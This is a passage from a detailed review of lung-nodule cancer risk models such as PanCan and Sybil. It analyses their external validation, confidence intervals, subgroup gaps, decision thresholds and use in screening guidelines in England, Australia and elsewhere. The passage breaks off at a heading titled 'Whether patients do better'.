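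DeepLungIPN looks like the strongest model for incidental nodules, but only its Pittsburgh result comes from external validation. Its developers trained it on the Vanderbilt, DECAMP and Colorado patients, so the AUCs Li reports for those groups are cross-validated.

The type of cancer may also affect the ranking. In the held-out NLST patients, Sybil's AUC was 0.899 for non-small cell lung cancer, the more common type, and 0.728 for small cell lung cancer, which grows fast and has often spread before it is found. However, only 18 of those patients had small cell cancer, and Sybil's AUC was 0.701 for both types among the Vanderbilt patients with incidental nodules.

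### Whether the drop at Vanderbilt could be chance

Sybil's AUC was 0.881 on the NLST patients and 0.779 in Vanderbilt's screening programme. Li gives the Vanderbilt figure a 95% confidence interval of 0.768 to 0.789, but this interval doesn't rule out chance as the reason for the difference. Li drew 1,000 random resamples of the patients, calculated the AUC in each, and reported an interval for the average of those AUCs. Such an interval gets narrower as more resamples are drawn, even if the number of patients stays the same.

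An ordinary confidence interval describes how much the AUC might change if the study had enrolled other patients, and here the 24 cancers largely determine it. If just one of them had scored below every cancer-free patient instead of above them all, the AUC would be 0.04 lower. A standard formula by Hanley and McNeil gives these intervals:

| | AUC | Li's interval | Ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
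| Sybil, held-out NLST | 0.881 | 0.877 to 0.885 | 0.84 to 0.92 |
| Sybil, Vanderbilt programme | 0.779 | 0.768 to 0.789 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| PanCan model, Pittsburgh | 0.885 | 0.883 to 0.886 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| PanCan model, Vanderbilt biopsies | 0.497 | 0.494 to 0.499 | 0.44 to 0.56 |

(The last column is not in Li's paper. It is a rough calculation from the published AUCs and patient counts.)

Sybil's drop of 0.10 at Vanderbilt has a confidence interval of about −0.01 to 0.22 and a p-value of roughly 0.09, so the true loss could be large or zero. Sybil's result at Duke, based on 94 cancers, is better evidence of a real loss. The PanCan model's fall from 0.885 to 0.497 is far too large to be due to chance.

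Li's significance tests have the same weakness because they also compare resampled AUCs. Li marks DeepLungScreening's AUC of 0.810 at Vanderbilt as significantly better than Sybil's 0.779, but 24 cancers are too few to be that confident in a difference of 0.03.

### A new hospital or a new setting

Li concluded that moving a model to another hospital usually reduces its performance more than using it in another clinical setting at the same hospital. For example, Sybil performed worse at Vanderbilt than in the NLST, though both were screening settings, while Liao and colleagues' network had similar AUCs in two different groups at Vanderbilt (0.644 and 0.662).

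Sybil's results at Vanderbilt don't fit this well. Its AUC there was 0.779 in screening, 0.763 in patients with three scans, 0.700 for incidental nodules and 0.623 for biopsied nodules. This 0.16 range within one medical centre is larger than the drop between the two screening groups.

A model's AUC can also differ between hospitals in the same clinical setting. Sybil's AUC on incidental nodules was 0.889 in Pittsburgh and 0.606 in DECAMP. The DECAMP figure is low at least partly because the researchers matched benign and malignant nodules on size. AUCs in the other three groups still ranged from 0.700 to 0.889, although all three had the same entry rule, an incidental nodule of 6 to 30 mm.

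The patients studied for that rule differed by site. At Vanderbilt, 35% had previously had cancer, compared with 2.6% in Pittsburgh. A nodule in someone with an earlier cancer may have spread from that cancer, and the PanCan study excluded such people. None of the Pittsburgh patients were never-smokers, compared with 19% in Colorado. Dinnessen and colleagues, who also excluded people with an earlier cancer, found that the Radboud classifier ranked incidental nodules about as well as screening nodules.

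The Vanderbilt patients were older than those in the NLST, and their CT scans had thinner slices and were made about ten years later. This makes the effects of site and clinical setting hard to separate. To distinguish them, researchers would need several hospitals that each supplied, under the same rules, a screening group and a group with incidentally found nodules.

### Nodules that doctors have already chosen for biopsy

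The lowest AUCs came from Li's test of four models on 373 Vanderbilt patients who had a biopsy through a bronchoscope. Sybil, the Mayo Clinic model and Liao and colleagues' network each had an AUC of about 0.62, and the PanCan model had an AUC of 0.497, no better than guessing.

A good model can do this badly here. Suppose, for example, that it scores 1,000 nodules and every predicted risk is exactly right.

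| Predicted risk | Nodules | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 8 | 792 |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 |

The AUC over all 1,000 nodules is 0.88. If doctors biopsy only the 200 nodules that score 20% or 40%, the AUC among those is 0.62. The AUC is lower because this group leaves out the 792 benign nodules that are easy to classify, not because the model is worse.

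Biopsy decisions can further reduce a model's performance because doctors use information that the model lacks. They might biopsy a small, smooth nodule only if it has grown or the patient has had cancer before. Among biopsied nodules, being small and smooth is then no longer strong evidence that a nodule is benign. The PanCan model relies heavily on size and spiculation, and it has no term for growth or for an earlier cancer, which 52% of these patients had.

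A unit error may also have contributed to the PanCan model's 0.497. Li's table gives the average size of the biopsied nodules as 2.2 mm, which must mean 2.2 cm, since doctors don't biopsy 2 mm nodules through a bronchoscope. If the centimetre values were also entered into the equation as millimetres, the size term would have outweighed the others. The equation uses the inverse square root of size, which changes much faster at small values, so the difference between a 10 mm and a 30 mm nodule would have counted about three times as much as it should. Li does not report which unit the calculation used.

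Results at other hospitals show a similar pattern. The Optellum tool also did worse in Heidelberg when Tokur and colleagues counted only nodules with a tissue diagnosis. *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* (Li, Salehjahromi and colleagues, 2025) followed 301 patients at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas whose nodules had not shrunk for at least three months. It excluded nodules that looked clearly benign, as well as highly suspicious ones that were large or fast-growing. Lung cancer developed in 62 patients. The PanCan model's AUC was 0.679 (95% confidence interval 0.595 to 0.763) and Sybil's was 0.666 (0.597 to 0.740).

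Contrast dye accounts for little of Sybil's drop in performance at MD Anderson. The team there suspected that dye might be lowering its accuracy, because its developers had trained it on scans without dye, but the AUC was 0.688 on scans without dye and 0.651 on scans with it.

At MD Anderson, the PanCan model's predicted risks were mostly too low, whereas in the NLST they were too high. Of the 183 patients with a predicted risk below 10%, 24 (13%) developed lung cancer. The team also reviewed 130 patients with lung cancer who had a persistent nodule on earlier scans, and 39% of them had a predicted risk below 10%. Many of these low-risk predictions were for patients with ten or more nodules. The equation lowers the odds for each extra nodule, so a patient with ten has 39% lower odds than an otherwise identical patient with four.

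### Sybil in other screening programmes

Mikhael and colleagues tested Sybil in two hospitals when they introduced it, and other groups have since tried it on quite different populations.

| Where | Tested on | One-year AUC | Over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLST, held-out part | 6,282 scans | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Massachusetts General Hospital | 8,821 scans | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Chang Gung Memorial Hospital, Taiwan | 12,280 scans | 0.94 | 0.80 |
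| A US health system, 2015–2021 | 6,127 people | 0.89 | 0.87 women, 0.79 men |
| UI Health, Chicago, 2014–2024 | 2,092 people | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| A check-up centre, Korean study | 18,057 people | 0.91 | 0.74 |

For the NLST, Massachusetts General and Chang Gung, the six-year figure is a concordance index. This is the chance that, of two people, the one diagnosed with cancer sooner had the higher score. It is similar to an AUC but not interchangeable with one.

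Massachusetts General is an external site but not an independent one, because some of Sybil's developers work there. Sybil's one-year AUC was lower there than on the NLST, but its six-year AUC was higher, so even a single hospital can't be called simply harder or easier than the NLST. Sybil also ranked the Taiwanese patients well by risk, although they included people who had never smoked.

The Chicago test matters because earlier American tests of Sybil were in groups that were more than 90% White. *Sybil AI Model Demonstrates Strong Performance in Predicting Lung Cancer Risk* (Behrman, 2025) describes the results, which researchers presented at a conference. Of the participants, 62% were non-Hispanic Black, 16% non-Hispanic White, 13% Hispanic and 4% Asian. The two-year AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.86 in Sybil's original NLST test and 0.779 at Vanderbilt. The researchers said the results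 also held among Black participants alone and after they left out cancers diagnosed within three months, but Behrman gives no figures for either. With 68 cancers over as much as ten years of follow-up, an AUC for one group in one year would be imprecise.

### Cancers that are not visible yet

Sybil's developers meant it to predict future cancer as well as find existing cancer. Lee, Chae and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this ability in *External Testing of a Deep Learning Model for Lung Cancer Risk*. They applied Sybil to scans of people aged 50 to 80 at a single check-up centre and found 92 lung cancers within six years. They then separated cancers that were visible on the first scan from those that only appeared later.

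| | People | Cancers | AUC, visible cancers | AUC, future cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 20 pack-years | 2,848 | 24 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Never smoked or smoked lightly | 9,943 | 41 | 0.89 | 0.56 |

Sybil did well on visible cancers in both groups, but its performance on future cancers in people who had smoked little or never was close to chance (0.56). Even if all 41 cancers in that group had been future ones, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.47 to 0.65. Some of the 41 were visible, so the actual interval must be wider.

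A likely reason is that never-smokers' scans usually lack the damage, such as emphysema, that goes along with a higher risk in heavy smokers before any tumour appears. Sybil's developers also trained it entirely on smokers. Lee and colleagues do not report a test of this explanation in their abstract.

A second Korean group reached a more hopeful conclusion. According to the ATS press release *Deep Learning Can Predict Lung Cancer Risk from Single LDCT Scan* (2025), Sybil performed well at one and six years in more than 21,000 people who had arranged their own screening, including never-smokers. The group thinks it could identify people who may safely stop screening. The press release gives no AUCs and doesn't separate visible from future cancers, so the two Korean studies may well agree. If most early diagnoses are cancers already visible on the scan, Sybil can have a good overall AUC and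 still miss future ones. Those misses would matter most for people who stopped screening because of a low Sybil score.

The Korean data also suggest a problem with using the PanCan model in Asian screening, because the model has no smoking term. In Lee and colleagues' sample, the cancer rate was 0.84% in heavy smokers and 0.41% in people who had smoked little or never. If nodules were about equally common in both groups, the average nodule would be about half as likely to be malignant in the second group, and the model could not account for this difference. A single new intercept for the whole centre would then underestimate risk in heavy smokers and overestimate it in everyone else.

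### Women and men, Black and White participants

Gaur and colleagues also compared their three models' results between patient groups, using the 5,911 NLST scans described earlier, 581 of which showed cancer. This is internal validation, so any differences between groups could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

Sybil's one-year AUC was 0.88 in women (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 0.90) and 0.81 in men (0.78 to 0.84). The Radboud classifier's AUC was 0.89 in both sexes. The table shows how many cancers each model flagged at the threshold where it cleared 90% of all cancer-free scans.

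| | Women | Men | Black participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with cancer | 244 | 337 | 28 | 530 |
| Radboud classifier | 71% | 66% | 39% | 69% |
| Sybil | 66% | 53% | 43% | 59% |
| PanCan model (2b) | 47% | 33% | 36% | 38% |

The PanCan model's gap between the sexes comes largely from its equation, which adds 0.60 to every woman's index. A woman's nodule therefore scores higher than an otherwise identical nodule in a man, whether or not it is malignant. At the threshold that detected 90% of cancers overall, only 37% of women without cancer scored below the threshold, compared with 50% of men without cancer.

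Gaur and colleagues then checked whether other differences between the groups explained the gaps. For each gap, they took the ten characteristics that differed most between the two groups, such as smoking or work history. They split the scans by each characteristic and repeated the comparison in both parts. If the gap persisted in either part, they ruled that characteristic out as the explanation.

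Of the men, 34% had worked without a mask in a job that is dangerous for the lungs, compared with 13% of the women. Sybil's AUC was 0.79 for both sexes among people with this history, but the gap between women and men remained among everyone else, at 0.89 for women and 0.82 for men. The gap shrank only when people of similar height were compared, falling to about 0.04 and no longer being significant. Of the men, 76% were taller than 68 inches, compared with 6% of the women. Gaur and colleagues don't accept height as a medical explanation, since it has no strong link with lung cancer. They suspect that Sybil has learned to use body size or sex as a shortcut.

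Tests outside the NLST only partly support the finding that AUC is higher in women. *Role of sex in lung cancer risk prediction* reports that, in the US health system, Sybil's one-year AUC was the same in women and men, but its six-year AUC was higher in women (p = 0.01). AUC was also higher in women in the NLST, but for a different prediction.

The Radboud classifier's racial gap in sensitivity is large but rests on very little data. The classifier flagged 11 of 28 malignant scans from Black participants (39%). The confidence interval is 23% to 59% (one table gives 21% as the lower bound), compared with 65% to 73% for White participants. The 28 scans may come from fewer than 28 people, because some participants had several scans in the test. The AUC was 0.82 for Black and 0.89 for White participants, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.14). At the 6% threshold the gap in sensitivity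 was smaller, with the classifier flagging 75% of cancers in Black participants and 89% in White participants.

Gaur and colleagues examined high blood pressure, among other characteristics, because 54% of Black participants had it, compared with 33% of White participants. The classifier's AUC was 0.93 for Black and 0.90 for White participants without high blood pressure, and 0.73 and 0.87 for those with it. The researchers concluded that high blood pressure does not explain the gap, since the gap persists among people who have it. But that group contains only 16 malignant scans from Black participants, and the classifier flagged 3 of them. Among Black participants without high blood pressure, it flagged about 8 of 12 malignant scans, close to the rate for White participants. The whole racial gap therefore comes from a handful of scans, and high blood pressure has no obvious connection to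 how a nodule looks.

Gaur and colleagues class both gaps as unfair under JustEFAB, an ethical framework in which a gap is unfair if clinical need does not account for it. They acknowledge having too few cancers to examine several characteristics together. They also made many comparisons, across seven characteristics, three models and three thresholds, so a few striking gaps would turn up by chance. Sybil's sex gap (p < 0.001) is unlikely to be due to chance. The racial gap could be, but Black participants made up only about 3% of the trial, so weaker performance is plausible and hard to measure.

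All three models also produced more false positives among people who had not finished high school. At the threshold that detected 90% of cancers, Sybil correctly classified as negative 36% of cancer-free scans from this group and 51% from everyone else. Age and nodule size explained the PanCan model's smaller gap, but not the gaps for the other two models.

### Training on local patients

In RSNA's news report *Limits in Generalizability Plague Lung Cancer Predictive Models*, Li recommends fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a model on data from patients at the hospital that will use it. The report also quotes Xiaonan Shao, a Chinese physician who wrote a commentary on the study and recommends methods that need only a few local cases.

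In *A hybrid computer vision model to predict lung cancer in diverse populations*, Salahudeen, Zakkar and colleagues (2026) built a model from CT images and clinical data and tested it on patients at UI Health in Chicago, where Sybil had performed well. A preprint with the same title reports AUCs of 0.63 to 0.72 for Black participants there, depending on the year predicted, with no such drop for White participants. After the researchers retrained the image component with more Black patients from UI Health, the AUC on held-out patients was 0.70 to 0.87.

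The improvement is large, but the two ranges may not cover the same people. The lower range is for Black participants, while the published abstract gives the higher one for a held-out UI Health test set in general. The held-out patients also came from the hospital that supplied the new training data, so the result doesn't show how the model would perform at a third hospital. Sybil's results at UI Health suggest that a model can sometimes work in such a population without retraining.

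At MD Anderson, researchers used the PanCan model's variables to train five new models on 70% of their 301 patients and tested them on the other 30%. The best, an ordinary logistic regression, had an AUC of 0.729 (confidence interval 0.597 to 0.861), compared with 0.679 for the PanCan model. The test set had only about 90 patients, about 19 of them with cancer, and the researchers chose the best model by its result on that same set, which biases its AUC upward. A neural network came within 0.001 of it, and two of the other models did worse than the PanCan model. The evidence that refitting the same variables helps is therefore weak, which is consistent with Winter and colleagues' finding in the NLST that new weights barely changed the AUC.

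Training a model locally requires local cancer cases, and screening programmes find few. At Vanderbilt's rate, a programme would need more than 7,000 patients to collect the 200 cancers that Winter and colleagues cite as a target for validation, and would have to set some patients aside for testing. Li's attempt to recalibrate the models failed in the Vanderbilt screening group, probably because there were so few cancers.

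### Adding earlier scans or a blood test

Li found that models with more information performed more consistently across groups. This was clearest in DECAMP, where benign and malignant nodules had similar sizes. TDViT, which compares scans over time, had an AUC of 0.823, against 0.662 for the PanCan model and 0.606 for Sybil. By the same rough calculation as before, the ordinary confidence intervals are 0.75 to 0.90 for TDViT and 0.51 to 0.70 for Sybil, so TDViT's gain over Sybil is probably real. This gain also agrees with the Radboud group's finding that an earlier scan helps on size-matched nodules.

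TDViT's advantage disappeared on ordinary screening patients: in the held-out NLST group, it scored 0.797 and Sybil scored 0.881. TDViT uses only selected regions of the lung, while Sybil uses the whole chest. Nodule growth also adds less information when nodule size already separates most cancers from benign nodules.

Earlier scans are also often missing. In the Vanderbilt programme, Li could not test the models that need them, because only six of the patients with cancer had more than one scan. People having a baseline scan have no earlier scans either.

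DeepLungIPN's AUC of 0.936 in Pittsburgh is the only external evidence on the blood test. It is 0.05 higher than the AUCs of Sybil and the PanCan model, but with only 48 cancers its ordinary confidence interval starts at about 0.89, so the true difference could be small. Unlike the other two, DeepLungIPN also combines clinical facts with the image. The Pittsburgh result doesn't show how much the blood test contributes, because there is no version of the model without the protein to compare it with.

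### Choosing a model for each patient group

If no model is best everywhere, a hospital could use whichever does best on patients like its own. In *Cohort-Aware Agents for Individualized Lung Cancer Risk Prediction*, Qu, Luna and colleagues (2025) automated this choice for Li's eight models and nine groups. They put 70% of the patients in a database. For each of the other 1,123, a search program found the 15 most similar patients in the database and identified the most common group among them. A small language model then selected the prediction model that had performed best in that group.

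| Strategy | Average AUC over the nine groups |
|---|---|
| DeepLungScreening for everyone | 0.718 |
| DeepLungIPN for everyone | 0.723 |
| Sybil for everyone | 0.785 |
| Best model for each group | 0.832 |
| Automated choice for each patient | 0.843 |

Using the best model for each group gave an average AUC 0.05 higher than Sybil's, but part of that gain comes from how the models were chosen. In every group, the best AUC is the highest of the three single-model AUCs on the same test patients. Choosing models this way cannot lower the average, and some groups had as few as 31 test patients. A fair test would require choosing the models on one set of patients and measuring their AUCs on another.

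The automated version put 67% of patients in the right group. It correctly placed nearly everyone from the Vanderbilt screening and biopsy groups but only 3 of 31 from Pittsburgh, and it assigned only four people to Pittsburgh in total. Its AUC for Pittsburgh was nevertheless 1.000, probably because Qu and colleagues calculated each AUC over the patients the program assigned to a group, not those who belonged to it. If so, the AUCs of 0.843 and 0.832 describe different sets of patients, and the difference between them means little.

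Two of the nine groups also contain nearly the same NLST patients. Unless the researchers split the data by person, many test patients also had records in the database under the other label.

All the test patients came from hospitals already in the database. The database would have no record of which model works at a new hospital, and the search would match that hospital's patients to whichever known group they resembled in age, smoking and scan features. The program's mistakes show that Pittsburgh and Vanderbilt look alike by those measures, yet the PanCan model's AUC was 0.885 in one and 0.716 in the other.

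## Decision thresholds and the evidence needed for clinical use

Once a hospital has chosen a model, it still needs a rule for acting on the scores. Screening programmes in England, Australia and British Columbia have such rules for the PanCan model, and the published cut-offs range from 1.5% to 30%. A good AUC is weak evidence that any of these cut-offs will work in a new place. Even within the NLST, a cut-off chosen on one group of patients to catch 90% of cancers caught 70% in another. There is now some prospective evidence for the PanCan model, from studies in which doctors acted on its scores and researchers followed the outcomes, but much less for deep-learning classifiers.

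### Why a threshold can fail when the AUC holds

Suppose a model scores four cancers at 4%, 7%, 15% and 40%, and six benign nodules at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 8%. The AUC is 0.875. A 6% threshold catches three of the four cancers and flags one benign nodule. A second hospital has identical nodules, but its software measures them slightly smaller, which halves the model's predicted odds of cancer for each one. The cancers now score about 2%, 4%, 8% and 25%. The AUC is still 0.875 because the ranking of the nodules hasn't changed, but the 6% threshold catches only two of the four cancers.

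Likewise, a new intercept lowered the predicted risk for the patient in the worked example from 6.1% to 3.6% without changing the ranking of any nodule.

Programmes can set a threshold in two ways. They can choose a predicted risk, such as 10%, which works as intended only if the predicted risks are accurate. Or they can choose the share of cancers they want to detect and find the score that achieves it. This works only if scores for future cancers are distributed like those for the cancers used to set the threshold, and if there were enough of those cancers to estimate the threshold accurately.

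### Four models and a target of 95% sensitivity

Schroeder, Knoernschild and colleagues (2025), in *Performance comparison of four published lung cancer prediction models*, tested the second approach on 1,353 NLST patients with a noncalcified nodule of at least 4 mm, 122 (9.0%) of whom had a malignant nodule. They scored one nodule per patient, the malignant one in patients with cancer and the largest one in everyone else. They chose each model's threshold using a random 270 patients, aiming to detect 95% of cancers, and then applied it to the other 1,083. They also tested the models' published thresholds.

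| Model | AUC, 270 patients | AUC, 1,083 patients | Threshold found | Sensitivity and specificity | Published threshold | Sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanCan | 0.87 | 0.83 | 2% | 92%, 55% | 12% | 63%, 84% |
| Mayo Clinic | 0.85 | 0.83 | 9% | 93%, 52% | 3% | 100%, 0% |
| Veterans Affairs | 0.85 | 0.77 | 27% | 90%, 45% | 20% | 97%, 20% |
| Peking University | 0.78 | 0.76 | 21% | 99%, 16% | 46% | 85%, 50% |

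(Sensitivity and specificity are for the 1,083 patients.)

The published thresholds performed poorly. At 3%, the Mayo Clinic model flagged every patient. At 12%, the PanCan model missed about 37 of the 99 cancers.

The new thresholds came closer to the target of 95% sensitivity, and the shortfalls for the PanCan and Mayo models could easily be due to chance. But the 270 patients used to set them included only 23 with cancer, so the thresholds depended on a few low-scoring nodules. When the researchers aimed for 90% instead, a difference of about one cancer among the 23, the PanCan model's sensitivity in the other patients fell from 92% to 70%, and its specificity rose from 55% to 81%. Both groups were randomly drawn from the same trial, so this is close to the best case for transferring a threshold. Another hospital would have different patients, scanners and readers.

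Schroeder and colleagues conclude that the four models offer minimal improvement in managing nodules. That looks slightly harsh on the PanCan model, which at a 2% risk threshold caught more of the cancers and cleared more of the benign cases than Lung-RADS did. Schroeder and colleagues sorted all 1,353 patients into Lung-RADS categories by nodule size and type. Counting category 3 or higher as positive, their figures imply that Lung-RADS caught 103 of the 122 cancers (84%) and cleared 598 of the 1,231 benign cases (49%). The comparison is rough because the trial had not recorded the size of the solid core in part-solid nodules, which Lung-RADS needs.

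### What a positive result means when cancer is rarer

Even if a model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same in a new setting, the probability that a positive result indicates cancer may change. For example, a threshold with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity could be applied to 10,000 nodules in three settings.

| Share malignant | Malignant nodules | Cancers caught | Benign nodules flagged | Positive predictive value |
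|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0% (Schroeder and colleagues' patients) | 900 | 720 | 910 | 44% |
| 2.8% (NLST, first round) | 280 | 224 | 972 | 19% |
| 1.1% (German trial, baseline) | 110 | 88 | 989 | 8% |

The third programme in the table flags only a tenth fewer nodules than the second (1,077 versus 1,196), but those nodules include 60% fewer cancers. At the same sensitivity, it would need a specificity of about 96% for 19% of its flagged nodules to be cancers, as in the second programme.

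In practice, sensitivity and specificity usually change too. At a 5% threshold, the PanCan model flagged smaller shares of both the cancers and the benign nodules in the German trial than in White and colleagues' NLST sample. Its positive predictive value was therefore about the same, roughly 20% against 19%, although cancer was more than twice as common in the NLST nodules. A fixed risk threshold on a reasonably calibrated model can keep the predictive value steady while sensitivity falls, as in the German trial, where ten of the 32 cancers scored below the threshold.

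### Where the PanCan score already sets the next step

The British Thoracic Society adopted the model early. *BTS Guidelines for the Investigation and Management of Pulmonary Nodules* (Callister, Baldwin and colleagues, 2015) recommends the full version with spiculation for nodules of at least 8 mm or 300 cubic millimetres. Patients whose risk is above 10% have a PET-CT scan, and doctors then recalculate the risk with the Herder model, which includes the PET result. If the new risk is below 10%, doctors consider further CT scans. Between 10% and 70% they consider a biopsy, and above 70% they favour surgery.

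The evidence for these steps is uneven. The guideline group graded the PanCan recommendation C for smokers and former smokers aged 50 or over, and graded its extension to all patients D, the lowest grade. According to *Pulmonary nodules*, the Herder model was developed using data from only 106 patients at a referral centre, where cancer was common.

Screening programmes have based their own rules on the same equation. NHS England's *Standard protocol prepared for the Lung Cancer Screening Programme* covers the English programme, which grew out of the NHS lung health checks. The International Lung Screening Trial's bands come from van Riel and colleagues and from *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol*, which also explains the Australian bands.

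| Programme or guideline | Nodules scored | PanCan risk | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Thoracic Society | 8 mm or 300 mm³ and over | Under 10% | CT at 3 months and 1 year |
| | | Over 10% | PET-CT, then Herder score |
| NHS England | Solid, 8 mm or 300 mm³ and over, baseline round | Under 10% | CT at 3 months, then 9 months later |
| | | 10% or more | Referral |
| International Lung Screening Trial | Baseline scan | Under 1.5% | CT after 2 years |
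| | | 1.5% to under 6% | CT after 1 year |
| | | 6% to under 30% | CT after 3 months |
| | | 30% or more | Referral |
| Australia | Baseline scan | Under 1.5% | CT after 2 years |
| | | 1.5% to under 6% | CT after 1 year |
| | | 6% to under 10% | CT after 6 months |
| | | 10% to under 30% | CT after 3 months |
| | | 30% or more | Referral |

British Columbia also uses the score to decide when a participant returns. Lam, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *BC Cancer Lung Screening Program*, describe scanning people every year or every two years after the baseline scan, with the longer interval suiting about two-thirds of those screened. They give no cut-offs but cite the International Lung Screening Trial's protocol as the source of the two-year option. The Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Lung cancer screening in Canada, 2026* (2026) lists the same arrangement, with software measurements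 of nodule volume used alongside the score.

Lung-RADS v2022 includes the PanCan model among its tools but has no cut-off for it. Lung-RADS categories depend on a nodule's size, type and growth. The probability of cancer matters mainly in category 4B, where it helps doctors choose between more imaging and a tissue sample, according to a review by CADTH, Canada's health technology agency.

Choosing a threshold also means deciding how many false alarms to accept for each cancer found. Among patients whose risk is exactly at the threshold, referral at 10% means nine benign referrals per cancer, and referral at 30% means just over two. Guidelines disagree widely on this trade-off. The European Society of Thoracic Imaging's recommendation, *Lung cancer screening with low-dose CT*, notes that the highest one-year risk at which people wait for their next yearly scan varies from 1% to 6%.

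These differences affect the 62-year-old woman with the 8 mm nodule, both with her original scores and with Winter and colleagues' corrected intercept.

| | Smooth, 6.1% | Smooth, corrected to 3.6% | Spiculated, 12.3% | Spiculated, corrected to 7.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Thoracic Society | CT, 3 months | CT, 3 months | PET-CT | CT, 3 months |
| NHS England | CT, 3 months | CT, 3 months | Referral | CT, 3 months |
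| International Lung Screening Trial | CT, 3 months | CT, 1 year | CT, 3 months | CT, 3 months |
| Australia | CT, 6 months | CT, 1 year | CT, 3 months | CT, 6 months |

(The first two rows assume that software could not measure the nodule's volume. An 8 mm sphere has a volume of 268 cubic millimetres, which is under the 300 limit. With a volume measurement she would have a CT at three months whatever her score.)

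The correction changes her care in at least one of the two cases under every set of rules. All four use the original equation.

### Why Australia uses the score only on baseline scans

Australia's national screening programme began on 1 July 2025. Its radiologists use the PanCan model for a participant's first scan and rules adapted from Lung-RADS for every later one, mainly because the PanCan equation has no term for growth. The adapted rules apply even if the earlier CT scan was taken before the person joined the programme.

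*The TSANZ Practical Guide for Clinicians*, from the Thoracic Society of Australia and New Zealand, adds that researchers derived and validated the model on baseline scans only. Rules based on size and appearance therefore apply to nodules that appear later. In the German trial, none of the eight models tested was acceptably calibrated on new nodules, which supports this caution. In England, likewise, a new solid nodule of 300 cubic millimetres or more at a later round leads to referral without a score.

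At follow-up, Australian radiologists call a nodule "growing" if its volume has risen by more than 25% and would double in under 600 days. Many other programmes use 400 days. The protocol's working group chose the longer limit because a nodule judged stable might not be scanned again for two years.

The group also split the international trial's 6% to 30% band at 10%, because small cancers may not grow measurably in three months. In one study of 76 cancers found by screening, only 7% had grown measurably in that time. Nodules scoring between 10% and 30% are seldom smaller than 8 mm, so reserving the three-month scan for them keeps most small nodules on a six-month interval. For example, if the spiculated nodule of the patient in the worked example measured 7 mm, her risk would be 8.4%, and she would return after six months.

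Some nodules never get a score, even at baseline. The Australian Department of Health's *National Lung Cancer Screening Program nodule management protocol* (2025) excludes growths inside the airways and certain cysts from the 30% referral rule. The equation has no variables for these lesions, which radiologists easily overlook. In the NELSON trial, 22% of missed cancers began as airway lesions and another 22% began next to a cystic space.

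### From good results elsewhere to reliance here

People who favour using a model often argue that it did well on independent trials, so a programme can rely on it. The conclusion follows only with five further premises:

1. The local patients resemble those in the trials.
2. The scans and the readings resemble the trials' too.
3. The trials measured the kind of accuracy that the local decision needs.
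4. The threshold works as well here as it did there.
5. Patients do better when clinicians act on the score.

A screening programme can partly control how closely its patients resemble trial participants through its entry criteria. The English programme takes people aged 55 to 74 whose six-year lung cancer risk is at least 1.51% on PLCOm2012, a questionnaire-based model, or who meet a similar threshold on another model. The International Lung Screening Trial used almost the same PLCOm2012 cut-off, so its results should apply fairly well in England. They apply less well to groups that the trials barely included, such as never-smokers, and differences in the models' performance between subgroups add to the uncertainty.

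Callister and colleagues advise treating incidentally detected nodules like screening nodules, but this is only a grade D recommendation. *Pulmonary nodules*, published eleven years later, describes the PanCan model as not directly generalizable to incidental nodules. The later view has better support. The model mostly underestimated risk at MD Anderson, where doctors were following persistent nodules, and it ranked biopsied nodules at Vanderbilt no better than chance.

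Scans and readings are most likely to be similar inside a tightly run programme. English sites must use slices of 1.25 mm or less and should keep each participant on the same make and model of scanner. Radiologists there report at least 500 chest CT scans a year. When a supplier upgrades its volume-measuring software, the site logs the date, and the supplier must either show that measurements are unchanged or prompt users to remeasure earlier scans.

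Such rules make scans comparable with one another, but the readings can still differ from those of the PanCan study, for example in nodule count. English radiologists must record at least two nodules, including the largest, and where possible all those over 200 cubic millimetres. Readers in the PanCan study recorded nodules of 1 to 2 mm. If the worked patient's report listed two nodules instead of four, her predicted risk would rise from 6.1% to 7.1% with no change in her lungs.

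Most validation studies report accuracy as an AUC, but a programme needs to know how a model performs at its threshold. Decision-curve analysis measures this by subtracting false alarms from cancers caught, with each false alarm given a weight set by the threshold. At 12%, a clinician accepts about seven benign cases per cancer. In Schroeder and colleagues' test group, the PanCan model at 12% caught 62 cancers with about 155 false alarms, which count as much as 21 cancers, for a net gain of 41. Flagging everyone would catch all 99 cancers, but the 984 false alarms would count as much as 134 cancers, a net loss. At 2%, the net gain is 82 with the model and 79 from flagging everyone, so the model adds very little for a clinician that anxious to avoid missing a cancer.

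Das (2026), in *Disentangling Lung-Cancer CT/LDCT AI*, mapped 278 studies of AI on lung CT, most of them about detecting or classifying disease. Only 13.3% included decision-curve analysis, while 28.4% included external validation and 20.1% calibration.

The NLST results are strongest as evidence against the claim that thresholds transfer. The best counterevidence comes from the International Lung Screening Trial, in which doctors managed 4,494 people according to their PanCan risk. *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol* reports the cancers diagnosed within two years.

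| PanCan risk at baseline | Participants | Diagnosed with cancer within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.5% | 3,381 | 8 (0.2%) |
| 1.5% to under 6% | 621 | 10 (1.6%) |
| 6% to under 30% | About 367 | 8% |
| 30% or more, or a radiologist's recommendation | 125 | 58 (46%) |

All four observed rates lie within their bands. The middle two are near the bottom of theirs, which could reflect the overestimation seen in the NLST or the fact that most people in a band score near its lower edge. Either way, the bands separated people well in a new cohort with thresholds fixed in advance.

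No deep-learning classifier has a comparable result. The European test of the Radboud classifier almost certainly did not use thresholds fixed in advance. Noa Antonissen, who led that study, told RSNA that prospective validation is still required.

### Whether patients do better

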